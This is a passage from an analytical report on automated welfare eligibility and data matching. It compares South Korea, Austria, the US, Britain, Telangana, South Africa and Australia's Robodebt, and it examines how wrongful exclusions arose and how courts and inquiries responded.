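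The government also raised the upper limit on the overdue debts the system counted, from 10 million won to 20 million. Until then, the system had counted only debts between 1 million and 10 million won, so someone whose arrears passed 10 million would have dropped out of that part of the data as their position got worse.

Kim Eun-ha traces most of the system's expansion to cases like these. The deaths of a mother and daughter in Jeungpyeong in 2018 led officials to widen the group it searched, those of a North Korean defector and her son in 2019 led them to make local investigations compulsory, and the Suwon deaths led them to add more data. Each change addressed a real gap, but deaths that reach the newspapers are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the people the system misses. A family that gets by on borrowing and skipping meals will probably never prompt a reform. To learn how many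 such families there are, officials would have to visit some people the model had not flagged.

### What the model can learn from visits

Officials record outcomes only for the people they contact, so the model gets feedback only about those people. If people with a single warning sign rarely make the list, officials rarely find out whether such people need help, and the records contain little that could raise their scores. Retraining the model on more records collected this way doesn't fix the problem.

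The outcomes also measure need imperfectly. In 2025 the support rate was 94.8% in Sejong and 89.8% in South Chungcheong, compared with 63.9% nationally. Kim Eun-ha notes that many local governments struggle to find private donors. The same family could count as supported in one town and unsupported in another, and a model trained on those results might partly reflect where charities are active.

Some recorded outcomes depend on whether officials can reach the person. In South Jeolla province, officials closed 2,681 cases in 2018 and 11,514 in 2021 because the home was empty, the person had moved or they had lost contact, according to Lee Jun-kyung's *Jeon Nam-do Councilor Choi Seon-guk Points Out 'Inadequate Management'*. They recorded these people as "non-targets", the same label that a family with no problems might get. If the cases enter the training data that way, the model will learn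 to give lower scores to people who are hard to find. The province also flagged 17.1% of the people on its lists at least twice, so a visit often hadn't resolved whatever set off the first alert.

Officials have little time for second attempts. Each was assigned an average of 66.3 people in 2019, 113.4 in 2021 and 95.3 in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Field Officials Overburdened in 'Crisis Household Detection' to Prevent Welfare Blind Spots*. The average in Jeju was 218.1. One official in Seoul had to investigate 100 households in a month or two on top of other duties. Many residents were day labourers who were out during office hours, and some lived in subdivided buildings without flat numbers. Officials could leave a notice on the door, but people didn't want their neighbours to know. The data were also about two months old when they arrived.

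More names would make these problems worse, so the Korean records support Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' case for adding capacity first. Gwanak, a district of Seoul, has tried a different source of names, asking estate agents and residents to report neighbours in difficulty. This brought about 20 households into the welfare system in a few months. The number is small, but neighbours can notice people who have no arrears on file.

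### Family allowances that start with a birth

Austria and Estonia have a much easier task. Since 2015, Austrian registry offices have sent the details of each birth they record to the tax authority, which checks whether the family qualifies for family allowance and, if so, pays it without an application. If information is missing, such as a bank account number, the authority writes to ask for it. Since 2019, Estonia's Social Insurance Board has sent new parents an offer of the benefits due to them, which they confirm online.

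Austria registers roughly 80,000 births a year. Each registration gives the agency a date, a place and at least one named parent, which is most of what it needs to know. The basic allowance doesn't depend on income, so the agency doesn't have to predict anything.

The agency can also check its payments against the register's list of children. If it pays an allowance for 97 of every 100 resident children, it can look up the other three and ask why. South Korea has no equivalent list of households in crisis.

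The families who still have to apply are mostly those with ties to another country, because a child born abroad doesn't appear in the domestic birth records and a parent who works in another country may have to claim there first. There can be many such families, as in Norway, where nearly a third of new child benefit recipients had to apply by hand.

### Free school meals in the United States

American children in households that get SNAP qualify automatically for free school meals. Under direct certification, states compare their SNAP lists with school enrolment lists and certify the children who appear on both, so their parents don't have to fill in a form. Congress made this compulsory in 2004 and phased it in over the next few years. In 2010, Congress set targets for the share of SNAP children each state should match, rising from 80% to 95% by the 2013–14 school year.

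The US Department of Agriculture reported to Congress that the national match rate rose from about 70% in the late 2000s to about 90% by the middle of the 2010s. States improved by matching more often and by accepting small differences in names and dates. A rule that qualifies every child in a household once a school matches one of them also helped. Under this rule, a child whose misspelt name prevents a match still qualifies for lunch if the system finds her brother.

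The match rate is close to what an agency would want to know because it is a share of all the children who should have been matched. Subtracting it from 100% gives an exclusion rate for children on SNAP, but that rate leaves out children whose families qualify for SNAP and don't get it. Suppose 100 children in a town are poor enough for free meals and 80 of them are on SNAP. If the school's match rate is 90%, it certifies 72 children, and the other 28 have to apply.

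Schools with enough matched pupils can give free meals to all their pupils. In those schools a failed match no longer excludes a child, though it can still affect how much federal money the school gets.

### Britain's Warm Home Discount

The Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the electricity bills of poorer households in winter. Before 2022, most working-age people had to apply to their energy supplier, and suppliers ran out of places. The government then replaced these applications with automatic selection in England and Wales. Pensioners on the main part of Pension Credit still qualified. Other households had to receive a means-tested benefit and live in a home with high estimated heating costs.

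The estimate came from property records on the home's type, age and floor area, not from the household's actual bills. A small modern flat can get a low score even if its occupant is ill, at home all day and paying a great deal to keep warm. The new rules also dropped disabled people whose only benefits were not means-tested, and charities warned that about 290,000 of them would lose the rebate.

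Automatic selection clearly helped people who had never got round to applying, but it made it hard for people who were left out to tell whether they had been wrongly excluded. Although a person can check whether she receives Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, she can't easily check whether a government formula rates her home as expensive to heat. People could phone a helpline if they thought the data were wrong, but those who didn't suspect an error had no reason to call.

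Under the scheme's own rules, a household with a low score was wrongly excluded only if its records contained an error, such as the wrong floor area. But a household with a correct low score could still struggle to heat its home, and many more did after energy prices rose sharply. The government dropped the heating-cost test for the winter of 2025–26, arguing that it shut out low-income households that were struggling with their bills. It expected the change to add about 2.7 million households, for a total of about 6 million, which means that nearly half of the households due a rebate under the new rule would have been excluded under the old one.

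Energy companies recover the cost of the change from all their customers' bills. The change also brought in some households that manage their heating bills well enough. The government evidently preferred this to continuing to guess.

### Why some schemes miss fewer people

| Scheme | What the system has to establish | List for counting misses | People it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Austrian and Estonian family allowances** | A birth and a resident family | Registered children | Families with ties abroad |
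| **US direct certification** | That a pupil is on SNAP | Children on SNAP | Pupils whose records don't match, and poor families not on SNAP |
| **Warm Home Discount, 2022–25** | Benefit receipt and estimated heating costs | People on the qualifying benefits | People with high costs in homes rated cheap to heat |
| **South Korea's detection system** | That a household is in crisis | None | People with few recorded warning signs or an old address |

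Proactive systems miss the fewest eligible people when the event that creates the entitlement also creates a record of it, as a birth does. Poverty shows up as unpaid bills only after some time, and not for everyone, so a system has to infer who is poor instead of looking it up in a register.

A separate list of people who ought to be selected also lets an agency measure how many it misses. Congress could set a 95% target for school meals because states knew how many children were on SNAP. Officials can then see which districts lag behind and look for the cause. South Korea's ministry publishes far more detail than most agencies, but nobody can set a target for the share of households in crisis it should find, because nobody knows how many there are.

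A backup route reduces the harm when a match fails. The sibling rule in American schools is one such route, and families don't have to do anything to use it.

These four schemes are in different countries and don't form a controlled experiment. The easy cases also have the advantage that family allowances go to almost all parents, so the agency barely has to separate those who qualify from those who don't. An agency that copied Austria's methods for a means-tested benefit would get a smaller improvement, because incomes, unlike births, can change after they are recorded.

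### Whom governments choose to enrol

Governments therefore have a practical reason to begin with universal benefits, as South Korea is doing. In August 2025, President Lee Jae-myung called the requirement to apply "very cruel" and suggested paying everyone and asking those who didn't need the money to return it. Edaily's *‘알아서 주는 복지급여’ 이름은?* (2026) reports that from 2027 parents will no longer have to apply for child allowance or parental benefit. Seoul Shinmun's *몰라서 못 받는 일 없도록… AI가 ‘복지 혜택’ 찾아준다* (2026) reports that the government also planned to start testing automatic applications for some other payments in October 2026. An existing government service that tells people about benefits they might be due has 4.15 million users, but they have to sign up and then respond.

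Hyon Joo Lee supports this order. She points out that the state's records don't fully cover shares, untaxed income, people's capacity for work or their bank details, and that much of the rest is out of date. She argues that paying means-tested benefits first and settling up later would make recipients responsible for officials' errors.

As a result, better-off parents will probably get their money automatically years before the poorest do. Records aren't the only reason. Moynihan and Herd argue that in the United States the choice is political. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration sent payments, with no application, to people who had bought subsidised health insurance through the federal exchanges, and $90 each to 20 million older people. Seven in ten of the insurance payments went to 13 states, where eight of the nine most competitive Senate races were being held, although this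 partly reflects which states use the federal exchanges. Meanwhile the administration was adding paperwork for people on the programmes for the poor. Moynihan and Herd are critics of the administration and were writing shortly before an election, but they think governments should automate more. Their examples show that an agency can pay millions of people from its records within weeks when politicians want it to.

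A draft rule in South Korea, open for comment until 9 December 2026, would let officials apply for benefits on a household's behalf without its consent in certain cases, according to Shin Do-kyung's *3회 이상 위기 발굴 가구 등 동의 없이 생계급여 신청* (2026). These cases include people whom the system has identified three or more times as at risk of dying alone, and households at risk of suicide after the main earner has lost their income. The rule might have helped the woman in Bangbae-dong, who wouldn't apply herself, but only if the system had been allowed to flag her.

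## Court cases and investigations of wrongful exclusion by data matching

Court cases and investigations start from people whom a system turned away, whereas South Korea's operating records describe the people its system selected. The cases and investigations can therefore show how a particular record led to a family losing its benefit. In three well-documented disputes, in India, South Africa and the United States, the systems mostly checked people who had applied for a benefit or already received it. Proactive matching relies on the same kinds of records and links between them, and can go wrong in the same ways.

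### Ration cards in Telangana

Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, gives poor families a card that lets them buy subsidised food. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, used to have one, which let her buy rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. A family in a city qualifies if it earns less than 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) a year, owns no car or business, and has no member with a regular job.

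Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, software that combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. From then on, the software could treat a family as owning a car if a vehicle was registered under a similar enough name. An investigation by Al Jazeera with the Pulitzer Center, published in January 2024, found that the software had matched Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

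Amnesty International (2024) explains how such a match can happen. The software first discards pairs of records that clearly belong to different people. It then scores the remaining pairs for similarity, apparently using name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. If a pair scores above a threshold, the software treats both records as belonging to one person, then groups everything linked to that person.

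Joan Pettit, in the invented example, lost out because software failed to link her records to her grandson's, while Bee lost out because of a false link. A looser matching threshold would have helped Joan, whose missing record supported her claim. But it would also create more false links, which can harm people like Bee when the linked record, such as a car record, counts against a claim. An agency therefore needs to know what each record will be used to prove before it can choose a sensible matching threshold.

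Amnesty argues that Telangana had a reason to prefer loose matching, since it had to justify the system's cost and every cancelled card counted as a saving. In a presentation to the World Bank, the state listed savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This is evidence of the state's priorities, but nobody outside the government knows what matching threshold it chose.

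Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The software can't have caused all of these cancellations and refusals, because the state only began piloting it for food cards in 2016. Officials said it matched a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. In 2019 the head of the state's IT department claimed he could trace anyone's digital footprint with about 96% accuracy, according to The Reporters' Collective (2020).

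Even a system that is 96% accurate could wrongly cancel many families' cards. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 families with cards own a car, and that the software correctly classifies 96% of owners and 96% of non-owners. It would flag 48 families that own a car and 38 that don't, so 44% of the cancellations would be wrong.

The only official count resulted from a lawsuit. SQ Masood, an activist with a Hyderabad non-profit, petitioned Telangana's High Court on behalf of excluded families, but it refused to hear the case. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of all the cancelled ration cards and said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck and had approved 15,471 (7.5%) of the 205,734 it had decided.

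The 7.5% figure, which Al Jazeera treated as the minimum share of cards the state had wrongly rejected, covers only families who applied for a recheck and got a decision. Families who knew they qualified were probably the most likely to apply, so the rate among all 1.9 million cancelled cards could be lower. The 15,471 approvals amount to 0.8% of those cards. If the undecided applications succeeded at the same rate, total approvals would reach about 37,000, which would still leave out anyone who had moved away, given up or never heard about the recheck.

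The rechecks may also have repeated some mistakes. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but not to agree with it. With the non-profit's help, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then refused her on the grounds that her family's income was too high, which Al Jazeera found was untrue. She had lost her card in 2016 and still did not have one in January 2024.

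Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied for a card in 2018. The state refused her in 2021, saying she owned a car, although polio had paralysed her husband's left leg and he couldn't drive. In November 2023 the High Court said she was eligible but would have to wait until the state next issued cards.

South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that when the state did invite new applications, in January 2024, it used the same technology to assess them. The state has since become far more generous. Hyderabad Mail's *Forum flags Telangana free rice distribution* reports a campaign group's complaint that about 85% of families now get free rice because officials ignore the income and land limits. If that is true, far fewer eligible families are going without rice, whether or not the data matching has improved.

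### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the pandemic put many people out of work. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million adults. An applicant must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as receiving no more than R624 a month in income or financial support.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' finances using two kinds of record. Banks report whether more than R624 entered the applicant's account that month, and SASSA searches for the applicant's name in databases of taxpayers, student aid and unemployment insurance. It therefore treats deposits as income and a database entry as evidence of a job or other support.

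Many bank deposits are not income. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, asked people who had failed the bank check what their deposits were. Of 230 transfers, 51 were money held for someone else and 109 were one-off donations, many possibly from the same household. Only 31 were payments for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes received the money through the respondent's account.

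The bank check can also count the same money twice. Suppose a woman earns R700 and transfers all of it to her husband, who does the shopping. More than R624 has entered each account, so both fail the check, even though they live on R350 each.

Nobody has counted how many people SASSA wrongly refuses. According to a SASSA statement, the agency turned down about 1.9 million existing recipients when it first added the bank check in August 2020, and agreed the next month to reconsider. Some of them may have had an income, which the rules at the time did not allow. Approvals also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in April 2022, but the people whom the lower limit shut out were not wrongly excluded.

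The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU and a team at the National Treasury. Because SASSA's employment data were one to two years old and South Africans change jobs often, they inferred that SASSA was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or 35%. Nobody had checked individual refusals to confirm this estimate.

Howson and colleagues judged that 71.7% of the people they surveyed had been wrongly excluded, but they had recruited only poor adults who missed at least one of three monthly payments. They also relied on respondents' own accounts of their income, and the researchers' employer, the Institute for Economic Justice, was suing the government over the grant. The survey is more useful on the reasons for refusal. SASSA attributed 71% of rejections to another source of income, while only 24.1% of respondents had sufficient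 means by their own account.

### Appeals that repeat the same check

Applicants could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence. Howson and colleagues report that an appeal consisted of rerunning the same bank and database checks. The woman whose mother sewed for the church could not have used an appeal to explain the deposit. Of the respondents who had applied, 84% had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% reported ever winning.

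The national approval rate for appeals was even lower. The government approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million, or around 1%, according to figures in George Herald's *Sassa turns down over 98%* (2024), although the department put the rate at about 2%.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from these figures. In The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*, the department's director of appeals credited better data checks with excluding many appellants. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners' lawyers called the 99% rejection rate a "massive red flag". The rejection rate alone can't show which side is right, because rechecking the same records will uphold a wrong refusal as readily as a correct one.

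### The South African ruling and the state's appeal

Campaigners had warned the government well before they sued. In July 2022 the Institute for Economic Justice and SERI (2022), a legal rights group, asked it to give more weight to what applicants said about themselves than to bank checks and official databases. The institute and #PayTheGrants, a community organisation, went to court the next year. In January 2025 Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled for them on nearly every point:

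- "Income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that they have a legal right to.
- The regulations allowing the bank and database checks are unconstitutional.
- People may submit new evidence on appeal, and may apply in person as well as online.
- The government may not stop paying approved applicants when the budget runs out.
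- SASSA must produce a plan to pay people it has already approved, since 10% to 15% of them were going unpaid each month.

Twala let SASSA keep asking applicants about all the money they receive, provided it applies the correct definitions to the answers.

The two sides disagreed most about why the government used such poor data. The Treasury called the bank check the most reliable proof of means available and warned that ignoring irregular payments could cost up to R60 billion a year. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and Twala could not see why officials would keep using them. He concluded that the checks were meant to save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

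On that reading, South African law entitled everyone who qualified to the benefit, but the budget covered only a limited number of people, and wrongful refusals helped to keep spending within that limit. The bank check leaves out anyone who had money pass through their account that month, whereas an open quota would at least try to pay the poorest first. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, argued on appeal that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly.

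The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury said the changes the campaigners wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. SASSA's lawyer acknowledged that outdated data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have it corrected. He added that replacing automated checks with human ones for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". Brickhill replied that the in-person option was only for the minority who can't apply online.

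Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant until March 2028. The monthly bank checks continue, more than six years after SASSA first refused people on bank data. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that SASSA has contracted six banks to carry out the checks until July 2027, for this and other social grants.

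### Arkansas and the missing reports

In 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to remove people from Medicaid for failing to meet a work requirement. The requirement applied at first to people aged 30 to 49 in the Medicaid expansion, which covers low-income adults. They had to spend 80 hours a month on work, study or volunteering, or show that they were exempt.

Arkansas used data it already held to excuse about two-thirds of the people subject to its work requirement from reporting. The others had to log their hours on a website every month. The state treated anyone who didn't report as not having worked, and after three missed reports in a year it cancelled their insurance until the following January. By the end of 2018, about 18,000 people had lost their insurance, almost one in four of those subject to the requirement.

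Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. In 2019 they reported that more than 95% of the people subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. A third of them had heard nothing about it. The share of Arkansas's 30- to 49-year-olds without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment didn't increase.

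These figures give a rough minimum for the share of removals that were mistaken. Of every 100 people subject to the requirement, about 24 lost coverage, but at most five were neither working enough nor exempt. Even if all five were among the 24, the other 19, or about four in five, were working enough or exempt. If the purpose was to get people to work, most of the removals were errors, though Arkansas could reply that it applied its rules correctly because reporting was itself one of the conditions.

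Some of those affected sued, and in March 2019 a federal judge stopped the requirement, about seven months after the first people lost coverage. He ruled that the federal government had approved the scheme without properly considering how many people would lose insurance, so he didn't need to decide whether any individual had been working. Sommers and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the lost coverage had returned after the ruling. Half of those who had lost Medicaid reported serious problems paying off medical debt.

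### Families judged as a single unit

During the pandemic, federal law stopped states from removing most people from Medicaid. That protection ended in the spring of 2023, and states began checking everyone's eligibility again. They must first try to renew each person using data they already hold, and may send a form only if that fails.

Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a mother whose pay rises may lose eligibility while her son keeps his. The state should then renew the son automatically and write to the mother. In many states, however, the software renewed people automatically only if everyone in the household passed. Otherwise it sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, the son lost his cover too, even though he still qualified.

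The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, wrote to every state about the problem at the end of August 2023. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and Washington, DC, had made the error and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. The states had not reassessed everyone individually, so some of these people may no longer have qualified.

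Under the sibling rule in American free school meals, one child's match helps the whole family, whereas in the Medicaid renewals one person's failure could cause the whole family to lose its insurance.

### Data matching for the national work requirement

A 2025 law extends work requirements nationwide. It covers most adults in the Medicaid expansion, which 40 states and Washington, DC, have adopted, and in similar programmes elsewhere, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). These adults will again need 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity, and states must generally start applying the requirement by 1 January 2027, as CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out.

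States must search electronic records before they ask anyone for documents. The National Law Review lists medical claims, education and employment records, and data from other agencies among the sources. CMS is building a data service called Emmy that will help states check whether someone is subject to the Medicaid work requirement and has met it, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS finalizes framework for Medicaid work rules*. Six states plan to use AI to process documents or match data, according to research by the health policy organisation KFF, cited by CBS News.

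PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* reports that if the data don't show whether someone qualifies, the state must tell them what information it needs and give them 30 days to provide it before ending their coverage. This is far better than Telangana's cancellations without notice, but the state still treats people who don't reply as ineligible.

The gaps in the data are again likely to affect particular groups, such as cleaners who work for cash and people who are too ill to work but haven't seen a doctor.

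Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirements early, on 1 May 2026. Its Medicaid director said income and health data could automatically confirm that about 74% of people were complying or exempt, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). The state estimated that as many as 28,000 people might have to prove they complied, and they may have to do so twice a year, according to Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026). KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that officials don't plan to hire more staff for the requirements.

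By the end of August, 533 people in Nebraska had lost Medicaid cover and the state had refused another 557 applications because people hadn't proved that they met the work requirement, according to *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* by the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed. Nobody has reported how many of these people were working or exempt. The numbers are low partly because the state checks existing members only when their renewal is due, so most had not yet been checked.

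Arkansas cleared about two-thirds of people automatically and still removed almost a quarter, so Nebraska's 74% automatic clearance rate doesn't guarantee a good result. How Nebraska handles everyone else will matter more. The state lets some people declare that they comply, which Georgetown CCF expects to reduce the losses slightly. Tradeoffs cites estimates that between 3 million and 8.6 million people nationwide could lose their insurance by the end of 2028, but these estimates include people who don't meet the requirement.

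### Why the errors happened and how long they lasted

| Case | What the law asked | What the system checked | Time from first losses to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telangana** | Whether the family owned a car | Vehicles registered under a similar name | About six years to a court-ordered recheck |
| **South Africa** | Whether the person had income or support above the limit | All money entering a bank account, and names in databases | More than six years, with no final ruling |
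| **Arkansas** | Whether the person worked enough or was exempt | Existing data, then a monthly online report | About seven months |
| **Medicaid renewals, 2023** | Whether each person qualified | Whether the whole household passed | Less than six months |

In each case the system used an easily obtained record in place of a fact that was harder to establish. That may be unavoidable when a state has to check millions of people. The more serious mistake was to resolve every doubt against the claimant. The systems treated a similar name as proof of owning a car, an unexplained deposit as income, and an unreturned form as a reason to end a child's benefits. If wrongful exclusion is the worse error, agencies should ask claimants about weak evidence like this before refusing them.

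In Telangana and South Africa, people also had to challenge the decision through a process that relied on the same system that made it. In Telangana, Bee had to trace a stranger's car, and South African applicants couldn't submit evidence that would have helped them. This can make a data error look like a settled fact, because an official can say that the claimant appealed and lost.

The American errors were corrected faster because one change could help everyone affected. A judge could suspend the Arkansas requirement, and states could identify the families that had gone through the faulty household test and restore their coverage. In Telangana, each false match involved different people and records, so officials had to review families one at a time. A shared federal service like Emmy could spread a single mistake to many states, but that mistake might also be easier to find and reverse.

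### People who never get to court

None of these cases gives a general error rate, because the people in them are not a representative sample. Lawyers and campaigners look for clients whom the state has clearly wronged and badly hurt. The Telangana petition described about ten families, and Al Jazeera visited three and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged them. The petition could have described the same families whether the state had made a thousand mistakes or a hundred thousand.

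The cases also give little evidence of how many ineligible people the checks kept out. Telangana didn't approve 190,263 of the 205,734 rechecks it decided. If most of those decisions were right, the original cancellations removed many families who didn't qualify, although officials could have removed them without cancelling Bee's card. A court can rule that a check is unlawful without measuring how many people it wrongly excludes or wrongly accepts, so a judgment is a poor guide to setting a threshold.

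A lawsuit also usually needs a decision to challenge, but a proactive system that overlooks Joan would never send her a refusal. In South Africa, a quarter of the survey respondents who had never received the grant had not applied for it. Howson and colleagues judged that about 70% of these non-applicants had been eligible in an average month, but the figures on rejections and appeals do not include them.

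## What the inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal found

Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands both came from governments trying to recover money, not from systems that offered people benefits. Each system looked for people the state had supposedly overpaid and told them to repay it, often when they owed little or nothing. Robodebt didn't use AI, since its central calculation was to divide a year's income by 26.

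Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal matter for proactive matching because of what happened after people noticed the errors. Both countries held inquiries that could compel evidence and question ministers and officials under oath, powers that campaigners in Telangana and South Africa did not have. The inquiries obtained emails, draft legal advice and internal memos that show what the people responsible for each safeguard knew, when they knew it and whether it changed anything.

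### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only a yearly total from each employer. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

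Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Robodebt divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. If earning A$1,000 a fortnight reduces her benefit by A$400, she gets a bill for A$5,200, although she was entitled to all the benefit she received.

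Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but it goes wrong for casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who loses a job partway through the year. These are the people most likely to have claimed a benefit, so Robodebt's errors were systematic.

Officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the person's income was steady. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the later royal commission into the scheme. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof.

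Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that it exists. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips for work that might date back to 2010, and the department treated silence as confirmation. The department had good reason to know that many people would not respond, because about 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot in May and June 2015 had not, far more than officials had assumed in the budget.

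The public argument about Robodebt's accuracy relied on figures that did not count wrongly calculated debts as errors. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But the 80% included debts based on income averaging, which could also be wrong. In a later version of the scheme, about 48% of people who got a letter had no debt. Between mid-2017 and mid-2020, staff or software still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

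### The warnings about Robodebt

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in November 2014, before the scheme began, the department's lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal but kept the method. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be no change to how the government assessed income, and the committee approved it.

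Front-line staff were the next to notice problems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in 2015 that the new process didn't give staff the information they needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later told more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what she wrote.

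Data protection rules did not stop Robodebt. In late 2016 the tax office began asking how Human Services was using tax data, but it kept supplying the data. Human Services had also kept old tax data that its own protocol required it to destroy, and used it to look for debts. The commission listed the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, among the bodies that did nothing to hinder the scheme.

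The department put the process online in July 2016, and by December newspapers were full of stories about people with debts they didn't recognise. The minister, Alan Tudge, improved the letters and website and had staff take a manual step before the system applied an average, but he didn't change the averaging or the burden of proof. His office also gave the media information about individual recipients who had complained, which the commission called an abuse of power. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the government put the system on hold, but the government kept it running.

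The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the best chance to stop Robodebt. His office began an investigation in January 2017 and asked for the legal basis of averaging. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with new advice that reached the opposite conclusion and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process in between. The head of Social Services also assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme was lawful, without having seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any advice existed.

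The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised how the department ran the scheme but avoided the question of whether it was legal. His office had drafted a passage on legality and left it out. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the royal commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave ministers something to cite against critics. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission still wrote that the Ombudsman had found the system consistent with the law.

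The same thing happened two years later. The Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality, and in March 2019 Renée Leon, by then head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was not uncertain. He removed the section. Within weeks the government's solicitors gave Leon draft advice that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects of winning, but Leon didn't correct what she had told him.

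How much of this was deliberate is still disputed. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. The anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, for misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Catherine Halbert, whom the royal commission had also found to have misled the Ombudsman. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. The two commissions agree on the documents and dates, which are a firmer basis for lessons than judgments about what people intended.

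### Why winning at the tribunal did not stop the scheme

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. He ruled the same way four more times.

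The department did not appeal, and its lawyers noted that there were no grounds to. This was worse for other people with Robodebts than an appeal would have been, because the tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions and only the two parties received the reasoning. Each time the department accepted a defeat, it lost one debt and kept the ruling out of public view. An appeal would have made the argument public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.

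It also failed to tell other tribunal members about the decisions. They heard later cases without knowing that a colleague had found averaging unlawful or that the department had let the finding stand. Some of them accepted averaging, and the department then cited the disagreement among members as a reason to continue using it.

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, told the royal commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 decisions each, on top of their other work. However, somebody had summarised the important decisions, including Carney's, and she had passed the summaries on to the department's chief lawyer.

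A government minister later cited 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled on the use of averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The scheme claimed at least A$1.763 billion in total from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. Individual appeals could not have made it too expensive to run. If the department had lost all 424 cases and cancelled an average debt each time, it would have given up about A$1.7 million, compared with the A$751 million or so it collected.

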